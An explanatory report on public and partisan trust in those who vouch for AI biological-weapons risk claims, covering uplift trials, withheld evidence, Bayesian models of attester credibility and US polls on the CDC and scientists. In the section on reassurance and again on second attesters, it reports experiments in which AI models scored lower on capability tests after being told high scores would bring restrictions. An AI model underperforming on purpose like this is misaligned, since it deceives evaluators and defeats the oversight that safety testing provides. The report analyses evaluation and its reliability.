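# Whose word on AI biorisk is believed: public and partisan trust in government science bodies and their alternatives

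## Why claims about AI and biological weapons need someone to vouch for them

An AI biorisk claim is a statement that an AI system does, or does not, materially help someone cause biological harm. AI companies, government agencies and academic researchers all make such claims, mostly about the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual fear is that a model could help people make biological weapons they could not have made before. Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, because a full account of what a tester learned from a model could teach readers the same thing. So the people who hold the evidence publish their conclusions, withhold some of the supporting evidence, and ask everyone else to take their word for it.

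Whether people believe a claim about AI and biological weapons depends a good deal on who vouches for it. In the United States, it also depends on their politics, since Democrats and Republicans differ widely in how much they trust scientists and government health agencies. The United Kingdom, where the government set up its own institute to test AI models, is a useful comparison.

### Uplift and how researchers measure it

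Most AI biorisk claims are about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with what they could do using other sources. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the word more broadly in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), to mean how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. No laboratory trial can measure that directly. Two honest speakers can therefore disagree about uplift because they mean different things by it.

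The cheapest way to look for uplift is to give a model a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test poses practical problems that come up in virus research. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within the experts' own specialities. But such a score measures what a model knows, and the test doesn't involve a human user. Turner (2026) devotes most of a review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, to the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk.

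In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it would have been to someone with bad intentions. The result is a professional opinion based on a transcript that people are reluctant to publish because it may contain dangerous information.

Trials with human participants come closest to measuring uplift. Two were published in February 2026, and readers who saw only the headline results could draw opposite conclusions depending on which trial they read about. Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favors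 the novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus, with a harmless one as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without. This is only limited evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, which makes them old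 for this field.

The two results are compatible because knowing what to do and doing it by hand are different skills, and AI may help much more with the knowledge. Yet a speaker could frighten or calm an audience by choosing which trial to cite, without saying anything false.

Nor is there a settled official method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a first draft of guidance on such tests only in November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for advanced AI.)

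### Withheld evidence

Withheld evidence means test results or details kept from the public because publishing them could help an attacker, such as the questions in a test, a model's answers, or the name of a pathogen. Governments also hold classified information about foreign weapons programmes, and without it an outsider may struggle to tell whether a particular kind of AI help matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says in its account of the report that research on these risks is either limited or could itself create harm.

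Claims about AI and biological weapons cannot be proven directly, because it would be illegal to run a trial in which volunteers build a weapon. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, and then argue about how far the results apply to real weapons.

Someone has usually reviewed even the public evidence before its release. Before Hong and colleagues released their trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing it and gave permission. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, and nothing suggests that they biased the result, but a suspicious reader will still notice the arrangement.

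AI developers also leave out information for reasons other than danger. They normally publish a report with each major model, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three gave few examples of test material, which could be hazardous, and little detail about the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out a model's best performance. Those conditions matter a great deal, and describing them will seldom help an attacker. Under the reporting standard used for the comparison, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should state whether the model they tested was the one they released and whether its safeguards were switched on. A low score with safeguards on may show only that the model refused to answer.

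Even where there is a law, developers face few requirements to fill such gaps in a uniform way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers keep considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and how they describe the results to the European regulator. Methods, baselines and formats differ, so the results are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company left out a detail for safety or for convenience.

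Too much secrecy can also obstruct international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

In September 2026, Anthropic described five instances in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques involved, partly, it said, to protect the scientists, whom it did not accuse of intending harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, had reviewed the report before its release. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" making use of AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. *Anthropic report*, by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), quotes the biodefence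 scholar Gregory Koblentz, who was much more cautious, as saying that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. People with no training in the subject have to weigh Anthropic's conclusion and the two experts' conflicting readings of it without being able to see the records.

### Who could vouch

An attester is a person or body that has seen withheld evidence and tells others what it shows. Many well-qualified people who comment on AI and biology do not meet this definition. Weber, for example, read a report in advance, but the newspaper's account does not establish that he saw the user records behind it.

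Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the best evidence on a model's biological risks, but they also sell the model. They can test it with the safeguards off before anyone else has it, and afterwards they can see what some users try to do with it.

Two government bodies exist largely to test AI. The US testing centre is in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The centre says in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity risks, and coordinates with the intelligence agencies. Its UK counterpart is now called the AI Security Institute, and the two have tested models jointly.

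The health agencies are better known. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks in the United States and leads the federal response to many of them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of biomedical research. But being well known does not guarantee an agency a place in the government's work on AI. When the US testing centre set up a taskforce on AI and national security, NIST listed NIH among the members, along with the National Security Agency and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, but did not list the CDC. The CDC may have joined since, as the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

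Intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign weapons programmes and about groups that might want such weapons. This gives them insight into intent that laboratory tests cannot provide, but they can rarely show how they obtained the information.

Other bodies advise the government from outside. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit institutions that assemble committees of volunteer experts to answer questions from Congress and federal agencies. JASON is a group of academic scientists, many with security clearances, who have advised the US government since 1960, often in classified reports.

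Independent groups make up the rest. Some run tests themselves, such as the non-profits SecureBio and Active Site, which did much of the work in the two trials above. Others, such as the RAND Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, mostly analyse risk and policy. The *International AI Safety Report* also belongs here, although governments were involved. For the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content.

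### Trust, trustworthiness and the direction of a claim

An attester is trustworthy if it deserves to be believed, whether or not the public believes it. People may ignore a careful agency or believe a careless one. Opinion polls measure whether people trust an attester, not whether it is trustworthy. To judge trustworthiness, one would want to know what the attester saw, whether it had the skill to interpret it, what it stood to gain, and how well its earlier statements had held up.

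How much an attester would lose by staying silent also matters, and US developers would currently lose little. In remarks that Gounder reproduces, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, credited Anthropic for publishing its cases but noted that it did so voluntarily and that no US government policy requires evaluating advanced models for biological risks on the scale of national security.

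An attestation can either raise an alarm that a serious risk exists or offer reassurance that it does not. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to new actors, in part because of AI. Anthropic offers reassurance about its models from 2025, which it describes as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says only that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

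That last position, withdrawing a reassurance without raising an alarm, is common and easy to misunderstand. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, according to the press release for the international report, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The phrase describes the limits of a test, but a worried listener may take it to mean that the danger is proven, and a sceptical one that the company found nothing.

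Reassurance also requires different evidence from alarm. One convincing demonstration can justify an alarm, at least to those who have seen it. Reassurance depends on a search that found nothing, so the listener has to believe that whoever offers it searched hard, with good tools and on the right model. The models' own behavior can also distort the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which AI models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low published score therefore offers little reassurance until somebody vouches for how the testers obtained it.

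### The audiences

Whoever vouches for a claim will be trusted more by some groups than by others. In the United States, Democrats, Republicans and independents already hold different opinions of the same agencies, so a statement that convinces one group may make another suspicious. American results may not apply to British voters, who have different parties and political disputes.

Legislators decide whether testing becomes compulsory and who pays for it. Some can attend classified briefings, after which they in a sense vouch for the claims to their own voters.

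Biosecurity specialists give less weight to a speaker's title and more to the method behind a claim. Koblentz told Gounder that before linking a piece of research to a weapons programme, he would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A public statement that names neither the country nor the institution cannot meet that standard, even if its author is honest.

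Other governments also pay attention to these claims, and some can demand more information than the public gets. Developers whose models fall under the strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act must assess biological risks, and they report to the EU's AI Office. GovAI wants the office to receive uplift results in a standard format. A government whose own scientists figure in a claim has an obvious reason to reject the claim, but it may also have the best information about whether it is true.

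## How far an attester's statement should move a listener

A listener who cannot see the evidence can still ask how likely an attester would be to make a statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If an attester would raise an alarm 90% of the time when a risk is serious and 10% of the time when it is not, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9. A statement with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, because the listener was equally likely to hear it either way.

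Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new belief:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the listener's odds before the statement, and the posterior odds are those after it. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

### A worked example

Suppose several people all put the chance that a new AI model poses a serious biological risk at 20%. An attester then makes a statement about it.

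A trusting listener assumes the 90% and 10% rates above. An alarm raises this listener's odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. A reassurance multiplies the original odds by one-ninth (10% divided by 90%), which lowers the probability to about 3%.

A suspicious listener thinks the attester leans towards alarm, perhaps because its budget depends on the danger, and so expects an alarm 98% of the time if the risk is serious and 70% of the time if it isn't. An alarm then multiplies this listener's odds that the risk is serious by only 1.4. Another listener might suspect an attester of leaning towards reassurance, for example a company that wants to sell the model.

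| What the listener thinks of the attester | Chance of an alarm if the risk is serious | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Belief after an alarm | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Leans towards alarm | 98% | 70% | 26% | under 2% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

The trusting and suspicious listeners agreed before the alarm and differ by 43 points after it only because they disagree about the attester. Neither made a mistake in reasoning. The rates a listener assumes for the attester express trust, and Bayes' rule does not ensure that they match the attester's actual rates, which determine its trustworthiness.

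In some fields a listener can look up an expert's error rates. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific…* (2024), a paper on forensic experts, argues that how far a logical listener moves should depend on data about the expert's past accuracy. A laboratory can collect such data by testing fingerprint examiners on prints whose source it already knows. Nobody has a comparable set of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless, so people have to guess an attester's error rates from its reputation and motives.

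People who agree about how far to trust an attester can still disagree about the risk. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines six people who all give a study of climate change a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% and so changes sides. Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3%. Two other Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they don't move. A pollster would see the parties move further apart, even though everyone gave the evidence the same weight. People with different starting points may still all want more testing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove roughly that when two people disagree, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own view.

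An attester may also report evidence of a risk rather than the risk itself. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* gives the example of an unreliable witness who places a defendant at the scene of a crime. A juror has to decide whether the witness is right, and then how strongly the defendant's presence points to guilt. Similarly, an attester might report only that a model outscored expert virologists on a test. If this would be true of 80% of seriously risky models and 30% of the rest, a listener who started with a 20% estimate of serious risk and fully believed the report would move to 40%. One who thought the attester was right nine times in ten would move to 35%. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the test score means, and a more trusted attester could do little to reduce it.

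### Statements against perceived bias

A statement goes against perceived bias when its conclusion is the opposite of the one the listener expected the attester to favor. In the table, a reassurance from an attester that leans towards alarm is stronger evidence than one from the neutral attester. It is 15 times as likely if the risk is not serious as if it is, compared with 9 times for the neutral attester's reassurance. An alarm from an attester that leans towards reassurance is also stronger evidence than a neutral attester's alarm.

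In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) worked out how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. He argued that an adviser who recommends against a policy he was known to favor warns a leader of its dangers more clearly than a neutral adviser could.

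Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, model an extreme case in which sources report the truth when they know it and otherwise report whatever they favor. Such a source contradicts its bias only when it knows the answer, so the listener can be certain when it does. A statement in line with the bias is much weaker evidence. If a listener initially gives serious risk a 20% chance, an alarm from an alarm-leaning source should raise that above 50% only if the source raises false alarms in fewer than a quarter of harmless cases.

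In the same model, people who have time to consult only one source should usually choose the one that shares their expectations, because its expected answer won't mislead them much and its unexpected answer would be decisive. For a listener who starts at 80% or 20%, a source with the opposite bias would be a better choice only if it misled less than a quarter as often. Calvert had also found that selective exposure can be rational, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value of its own. So a person who listens mainly to a like-minded attester may still have an open mind.

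An attester can gain only so much this way. The suspicious listener in the example expects an alarm about 76% of the time, so the persuasive reassurance should come less than a quarter of the time. The listener must also be right about the direction of the bias. An AI company's alarm about its own model seems to go against its interest, but a cynic may think the alarm advertises the model's power. The cynic would put the company in the second row of the table and treat its alarm as weak evidence.

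### Why interested attesters speak in broad terms

The example allows only two statements, but an attester could in principle give an exact figure. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a better-informed sender who wants something slightly different from the receiver, who then has to act. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof and confirmed that the theorem holds.

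Suppose a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the attester always wants the listener to act as if it were one point higher than it is. If the listener took exact figures at face value, an attester who found 4 would say 5. The listener would learn to subtract a point, the attester would add another, and the figures would lose their meaning. The attester can still be believed if it says only "low" for anything from 0 to 3 and "high" for anything from 3 to 10. The listener responds to these with the midpoints, 1.5 and 6.5. An attester who finds exactly 3 wants the listener to act on 4, which is halfway between them, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word.

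An attester's statement could distinguish up to seven bands if the attester's bias is a tenth of a point, but the listener learns nothing from it if the bias is two and a half points or more. Attesters can therefore communicate more precisely when their interests are closer to the listener's. But a vague statement alone doesn't show a conflict of interest, since an attester may also leave out detail for safety.

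### Ability, benevolence and integrity

A listener may doubt an attester's skill or its motives, and the two doubts have different effects. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. They name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. They wrote about relationships between two specific parties in organizations, so applying their scheme to the public and a government agency takes it somewhat beyond its original scope.

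In the likelihood-ratio model, doubts about an attester's ability bring the two rates closer together. Suppose a listener thinks an attester is honest but not very competent, and expects an alarm 60% of the time if the risk is serious and 40% if it isn't. An alarm raises this listener's probability that the risk is serious to 27%, almost the same as the 26% for the listener who suspected a bias. A reassurance lowers it only to 14%, compared with under 2% for the listener who suspected a bias. So an attester whose motives people doubt can still persuade them by saying something unexpected, but one that seems incompetent can't persuade them much with either statement.

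Ability is specific to a domain, so people may reasonably trust the CDC to track an outbreak but doubt that it can test a chatbot. A general question about trust in the agency would not capture this difference. Mayer and colleagues also argue that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust, and that predictability is not enough to create it. For example, an attester that always raises an alarm is predictable, but its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1.

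Integrity probably matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties but have little experience of the other side's benevolence. If this is also true of institutions, trust in a new AI testing body would at first depend heavily on what others said about its honesty.

### What a second attester adds

Suppose the trusting listener, now at 69%, hears the same alarm from a second attester who is just as accurate as the first. If the two err independently, the listener can multiply the odds by 9 again and reach 95%. If the second attester has only repeated the first one's finding, the listener should stay at 69%. If it repeats the finding half the time and otherwise does independent work, the listener should move to about 80%. But a reassurance from this partly dependent attester would bring the listener back to 20%, because an attester who disagrees with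 the first cannot have copied it.

Attesters on AI and biology could make the same errors for many reasons. They may use the same test questions or rely on the same company for access, and the US and UK institutes have tested models jointly. A model that deliberately scored low on tests could mislead them all at once.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In a simple case where *n* sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the group is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than two.

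Listeners seldom know how much attesters' errors overlap. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that in this situation, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to use a single source and ignore the others. This gives listeners some reason to pick one trusted body instead of counting endorsements, though the strategy is designed to guard against the worst case.

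Philosophers have argued over whether to count the experts on each side at all. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticized the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. *When experts disagree* (2006) agrees that this is often a bad idea, but denies that his principle about non-independent experts is true in general. A reviewer who reads another team's records shares all of that team's data, but the reviewer's endorsement is still evidence if they would have objected to a bad inference. If the reviewer would endorse 95% of correct alarms and 50% of false ones, an endorsement raises the trusting listener's confidence in the alarm from 69% to 81%.

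Adding attesters moves a suspicious listener less. It would take seven independent alarms from bodies with the same suspected lean to match one from a body the listener trusted. A single alarm from a body suspected of the opposite lean would move the listener more, from 20% to 79%.

Adding an attester can also change what the others say. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one sender may reveal less because another reveals more, and the receiver can end up worse off. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, find that a leader may do better to drop a politically aligned adviser so that a better-informed but more biased one stays truthful.

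### Party cues

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic. Most people know more about a speaker's party than about error rates in biosecurity testing, and they may go by the party alone. Kahan's account is more troubling. He argues that people give evidence whatever weight keeps their beliefs in line with their group's. In one experiment he describes, people's ratings of a scientist's expertise depended heavily on whether the scientist agreed with their cultural group. As he points out, this is compatible with Bayes' rule, which gives no method for finding the likelihood ratio. The lack of a method also makes the Bayesian model hard to refute, since almost any reaction fits some ratio chosen after the fact.

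Party cues may be a sensible guide when people cannot judge expertise directly. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) models a source that sees private information about a candidate and gives voters a version it may have altered. Someone hearing about withheld evidence is in much the same position as those voters. If the source shares a voter's goals, the voter can safely act as if the message were true, because any distortion serves those goals. If the source's goals are unknown, the voter may discount or ignore the message.

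If a source's goals are opposed to a voter's, the voter may rationally move the other way, so that an attack on a candidate increases support. The same could happen with an alarm about AI. If a listener thought an attester would raise an alarm 30% of the time when the risk was serious and 60% of the time when it wasn't, hearing one would lower the listener's estimate of the probability of serious risk from 20% to 11%. Such reversals can also happen without distrust of the source. *Change My View?* (2026) summarizes a model by Freeborn in which people who agree about how reliable the evidence is can still move in opposite directions because their background beliefs differ.

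The reply works only if the like-minded source knows something about the model. A party leader who has not seen the test results may share the listener's values but has no information about the model to pass on. And people who agree about taxation may have different interests in how a biosecurity test is reported.

Kahan offers a different defence, that it can be rational for ordinary citizens to believe what their group believes, because their opinions have almost no effect on the risk but may affect their friendships. That gives them a reason to conform, but no reason to think the group is right. It also doesn't excuse legislators, whose beliefs can affect whether companies have to test their models.

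The two accounts predict different responses to unwelcome news from one's own side. If people use party as a clue to a speaker's interests, they will find an unwelcome statement from an ally especially persuasive, because it goes against the speaker's perceived bias. If they are protecting their standing in a group, they will decide that the ally is not an expert. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) gives some support to the second account, since its subjects put more trust in messages that favored their party and changed their answers accordingly, even though the messages carried no real information.

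## Polls on trust in scientists and health agencies

Pollsters usually ask people whether they trust scientists or a named agency, not how often they expect that source to be wrong. The answers are the best general guide to the audiences for an AI biorisk claim. In the United States, confidence in scientists fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly among Republicans, and has changed little since. Trust in the CDC also fell among Republicans during the pandemic. From 2025 it fell among Democrats too, so steeply that in some polls Republicans now trust the agency more than Democrats do.

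### Confidence in scientists

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a share of 77% in Pew's October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults.

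Republicans account for most of the fall. Their confidence dropped from 85% to 63% between April 2020 and December 2021, and it stood at 65% in October 2025. Democrats stayed between 86% and 91% throughout and were at 90% in the latest survey. (Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.) The partisan gap is 25 points and has been about that wide since 2021. It is wider for the strongest answer, with 44% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans saying they have a great deal of confidence in scientists. Most people in both parties would probably listen to a panel of scientists, but few Republicans would start with strong confidence in it.

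Confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups that Pew asks about, including scientists, the military, journalists and religious leaders. Scientists still rank at or near the top. Confidence is at 37% for business leaders and 27% for elected officials, so AI companies and politicians who personally vouch for a model may struggle to be believed.

The General Social Survey, an academic survey, has measured Americans' confidence in the scientific community since 1973. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% through 2024, but the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. A writer could accurately cite the survey as evidence of long-term stability or of a sudden loss of trust, depending on which share they used.

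Small differences between pollsters mean little. In May 2023, the Survey Center on American Life (2023) used wording very close to Pew's and found 69% of all adults and 56% of Republicans confident in scientists. Five months later, Pew found 73% and 61%.

The best-known British series is the Ipsos Veracity Index, which dates from 1983 and measures whether people trust members of various professions to tell the truth. Scientists usually rank near the top and politicians near the bottom. Pew asks about acting in the public interest rather than telling the truth, so its percentages and Ipsos's are not comparable. The index also does not measure trust in health agencies, which is where trust has changed most in the United States.

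### Trust in the CDC and NIH

KFF, a health policy research organization, has tracked trust in the CDC since the start of the pandemic. In 2020, 85% of adults trusted the agency for information about the coronavirus. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults in January 2026 and found that 47% had at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. The two figures are hard to compare because one is about the coronavirus and the other is about vaccines, but trust clearly fell a long way.

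KFF's figures by party on trust in the CDC for vaccine information begin in September 2023, when 88% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trusted the agency. In April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term, 70% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans did. By January 2026, the shares were 55% and 43%.

A poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found a much larger change. The school's report, *One Year In* (2026), compares 3,343 adults interviewed in March 2025 with 2,205 interviewed in March and April 2026. Trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50%, after staying close to 75% since early 2022. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. The share of all adults who trusted the recommendations "a great deal" fell from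 38% to 12%, while the share who trusted them "somewhat" hardly changed.

Gallup asks people to rate the job the CDC is doing. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that 64% of adults rated it excellent or good in 2019. That share fell to 40% in 2021, as Republican ratings dropped from 70% to 16%, and reached a record low of 26% in September 2026. Democrats' ratings were 46 points higher than Republicans' in 2024 but 12 points lower in 2026. Only about 600 people answered the CDC question. If the parties had roughly equal shares of them, the margin of error on the gap would be around nine points, so Republicans' ratings are probably higher than Democrats', but the size of the gap is uncertain.

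| Poll | What it measures | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, September 2023 to January 2026 | Trust in the CDC's vaccine information | 88% to 55% | 40% to 43% | Democrats ahead by 12 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 2025 to spring 2026 | Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% | Republicans ahead by 33 |
| Gallup, 2024 to September 2026 | CDC's performance excellent or good | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% | Republicans ahead by 12 |

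Pollsters pay less attention to NIH than to the CDC, although NIH funds much of the relevant research and is a party to the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. In August 2026, 61% of 1,904 adults surveyed by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) were confident that NIH provides trustworthy information about public health, down from 74% in September 2024. The share who were very confident fell from 27% to 12%. The figures for the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were almost the same, which suggests that many people don't distinguish much between the three agencies.

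### Why the polls disagree

In late summer 2026, 26% of Americans rated the CDC positively in Gallup's poll, while 61% expressed confidence in it in Annenberg's. The polls measured different things, since someone may think an agency is badly run and still believe what it publishes. They also used different answer scales. Annenberg's figure includes people who are only "somewhat" confident, whereas Gallup's excludes the nearly one-third of respondents who chose an answer between "good" and "poor". Pew asks whether people have a favorable opinion of an agency. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that 47% had a favorable opinion of the CDC and 39% an unfavorable one when Pew surveyed 5,062 adults in the week to 4 October.

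The conflict between the KFF and Harvard polls is harder to explain. Their figures for the public as a whole are close, at 47% and 50%, but they differ on which party trusts the CDC more.

One possible reason is that the questions covered different subjects. KFF asked about vaccines, while Harvard asked about health recommendations in general. Republicans have particular doubts about vaccines. In KFF's poll, 28% of them were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, compared with 79% of Democrats. Republicans might well trust the CDC more on other subjects, while Democrats might still trust its basic facts about vaccines but no longer want to follow its advice. An Annenberg poll from February 2026 found 60% of adults confident in the CDC on public health and 59% on the safety and effectiveness of vaccines. That is compatible with this explanation, because opposite differences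 in the two parties can cancel out in the total.

But the subject of vaccines cannot be the whole explanation. KFF also asked whether federal health agencies base their decisions on science and whether they act independently. Neither question mentions vaccines, yet Democrats were slightly more positive than Republicans on both.

Differences in method don't explain the disagreement between the two polls either. Harvard drew all of its sample, and KFF most of its sample, from the same panel, which the research company SSRS runs. According to its press release, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), Harvard counts people who lean towards a party as members of it. KFF reports a large separate group of independents. Leaners tend to be less partisan than members, so including them would more likely shrink a gap than create one of 33 points. Harvard interviewed people two months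 after KFF did, but on a polling dashboard updated in July, KFF (2026) still reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trust the CDC for health information.

The remaining difference between the polls may come from question order, which Harvard lists as a possible source of error, or from wording. The polls all show that Democrats have lost a great deal of trust in the CDC and that their old lead over Republicans has shrunk or disappeared. Whether Republicans now trust the agency more than Democrats do depends on the question asked.

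All of these polls could also overstate trust, because people who distrust institutions may be less willing to join a panel that an institution runs. Only about 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit end up answering a given survey. Pew adjusts its results for volunteering and KFF for civic engagement, which probably removes some of the bias, but neither can adjust for trust itself.

### Does trust follow the party in power?

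The simplest explanation for the reversal is that people trust agencies when their own party runs them. Gallup's September 2025 poll found that Republicans' views of federal agencies had improved and Democrats' had worsened, a pattern that GovExec's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* (2025) describes as typical when the White House changes party. In the same poll, majorities of Republicans gave good ratings to three security agencies, whereas a year earlier no agency had received good ratings from a majority of Republicans (Gallup, 2025).

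The president's party does not fully explain these ratings. Republican ratings of the CDC were at 70% in 2019, during Trump's first term, but only 32% in September 2026, during his second. Between 2024 and 2026, Gallup's figure for Democrats fell by 45 points, while its figure for Republicans rose by only 13. In Pew's surveys from October 2024 and October 2025, before and after the change of president, confidence in scientists moved by no more than two points in either party.

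KFF's figures for Republicans are another problem for the theory. Their trust in the CDC's vaccine information rose by 11 points between 2023 and April 2025, as the theory predicts, but fell by eight by the following January, while their own party was still in power. Most of that fall came before September 2025, since KFF describes the January figure as similar to September's. This is weak evidence on its own, because the margin of error for each party in the January poll was six points. If April's was similar, the margin on the change would be more than eight points.

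Other polls give mixed evidence of a fall in Republican trust. CIDRAP's *New poll reflects broad American distrust* (2025) covers an Axios/Ipsos poll, which uses a different panel and found that trust in the CDC fell from 66% in December 2024 to 60% in June 2025 and 54% in October. An Ipsos vice president said that the decline came mainly from Democrats but that "Republicans are not immune". In Gallup's polling, Republican ratings of the CDC rose from 29% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. But *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Republican support for the Cabinet departments fell in 2026, so having an ally in charge evidently doesn't guarantee growing approval.

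The main alternative explanation is that Democrats reacted to what the agency did. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. The administration fired the CDC's director that August, and by January 2026 it had cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Harvard's poll from March 2025 is the best evidence for this explanation. Two months after Trump took office, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations, so the cause of their loss of trust came later.

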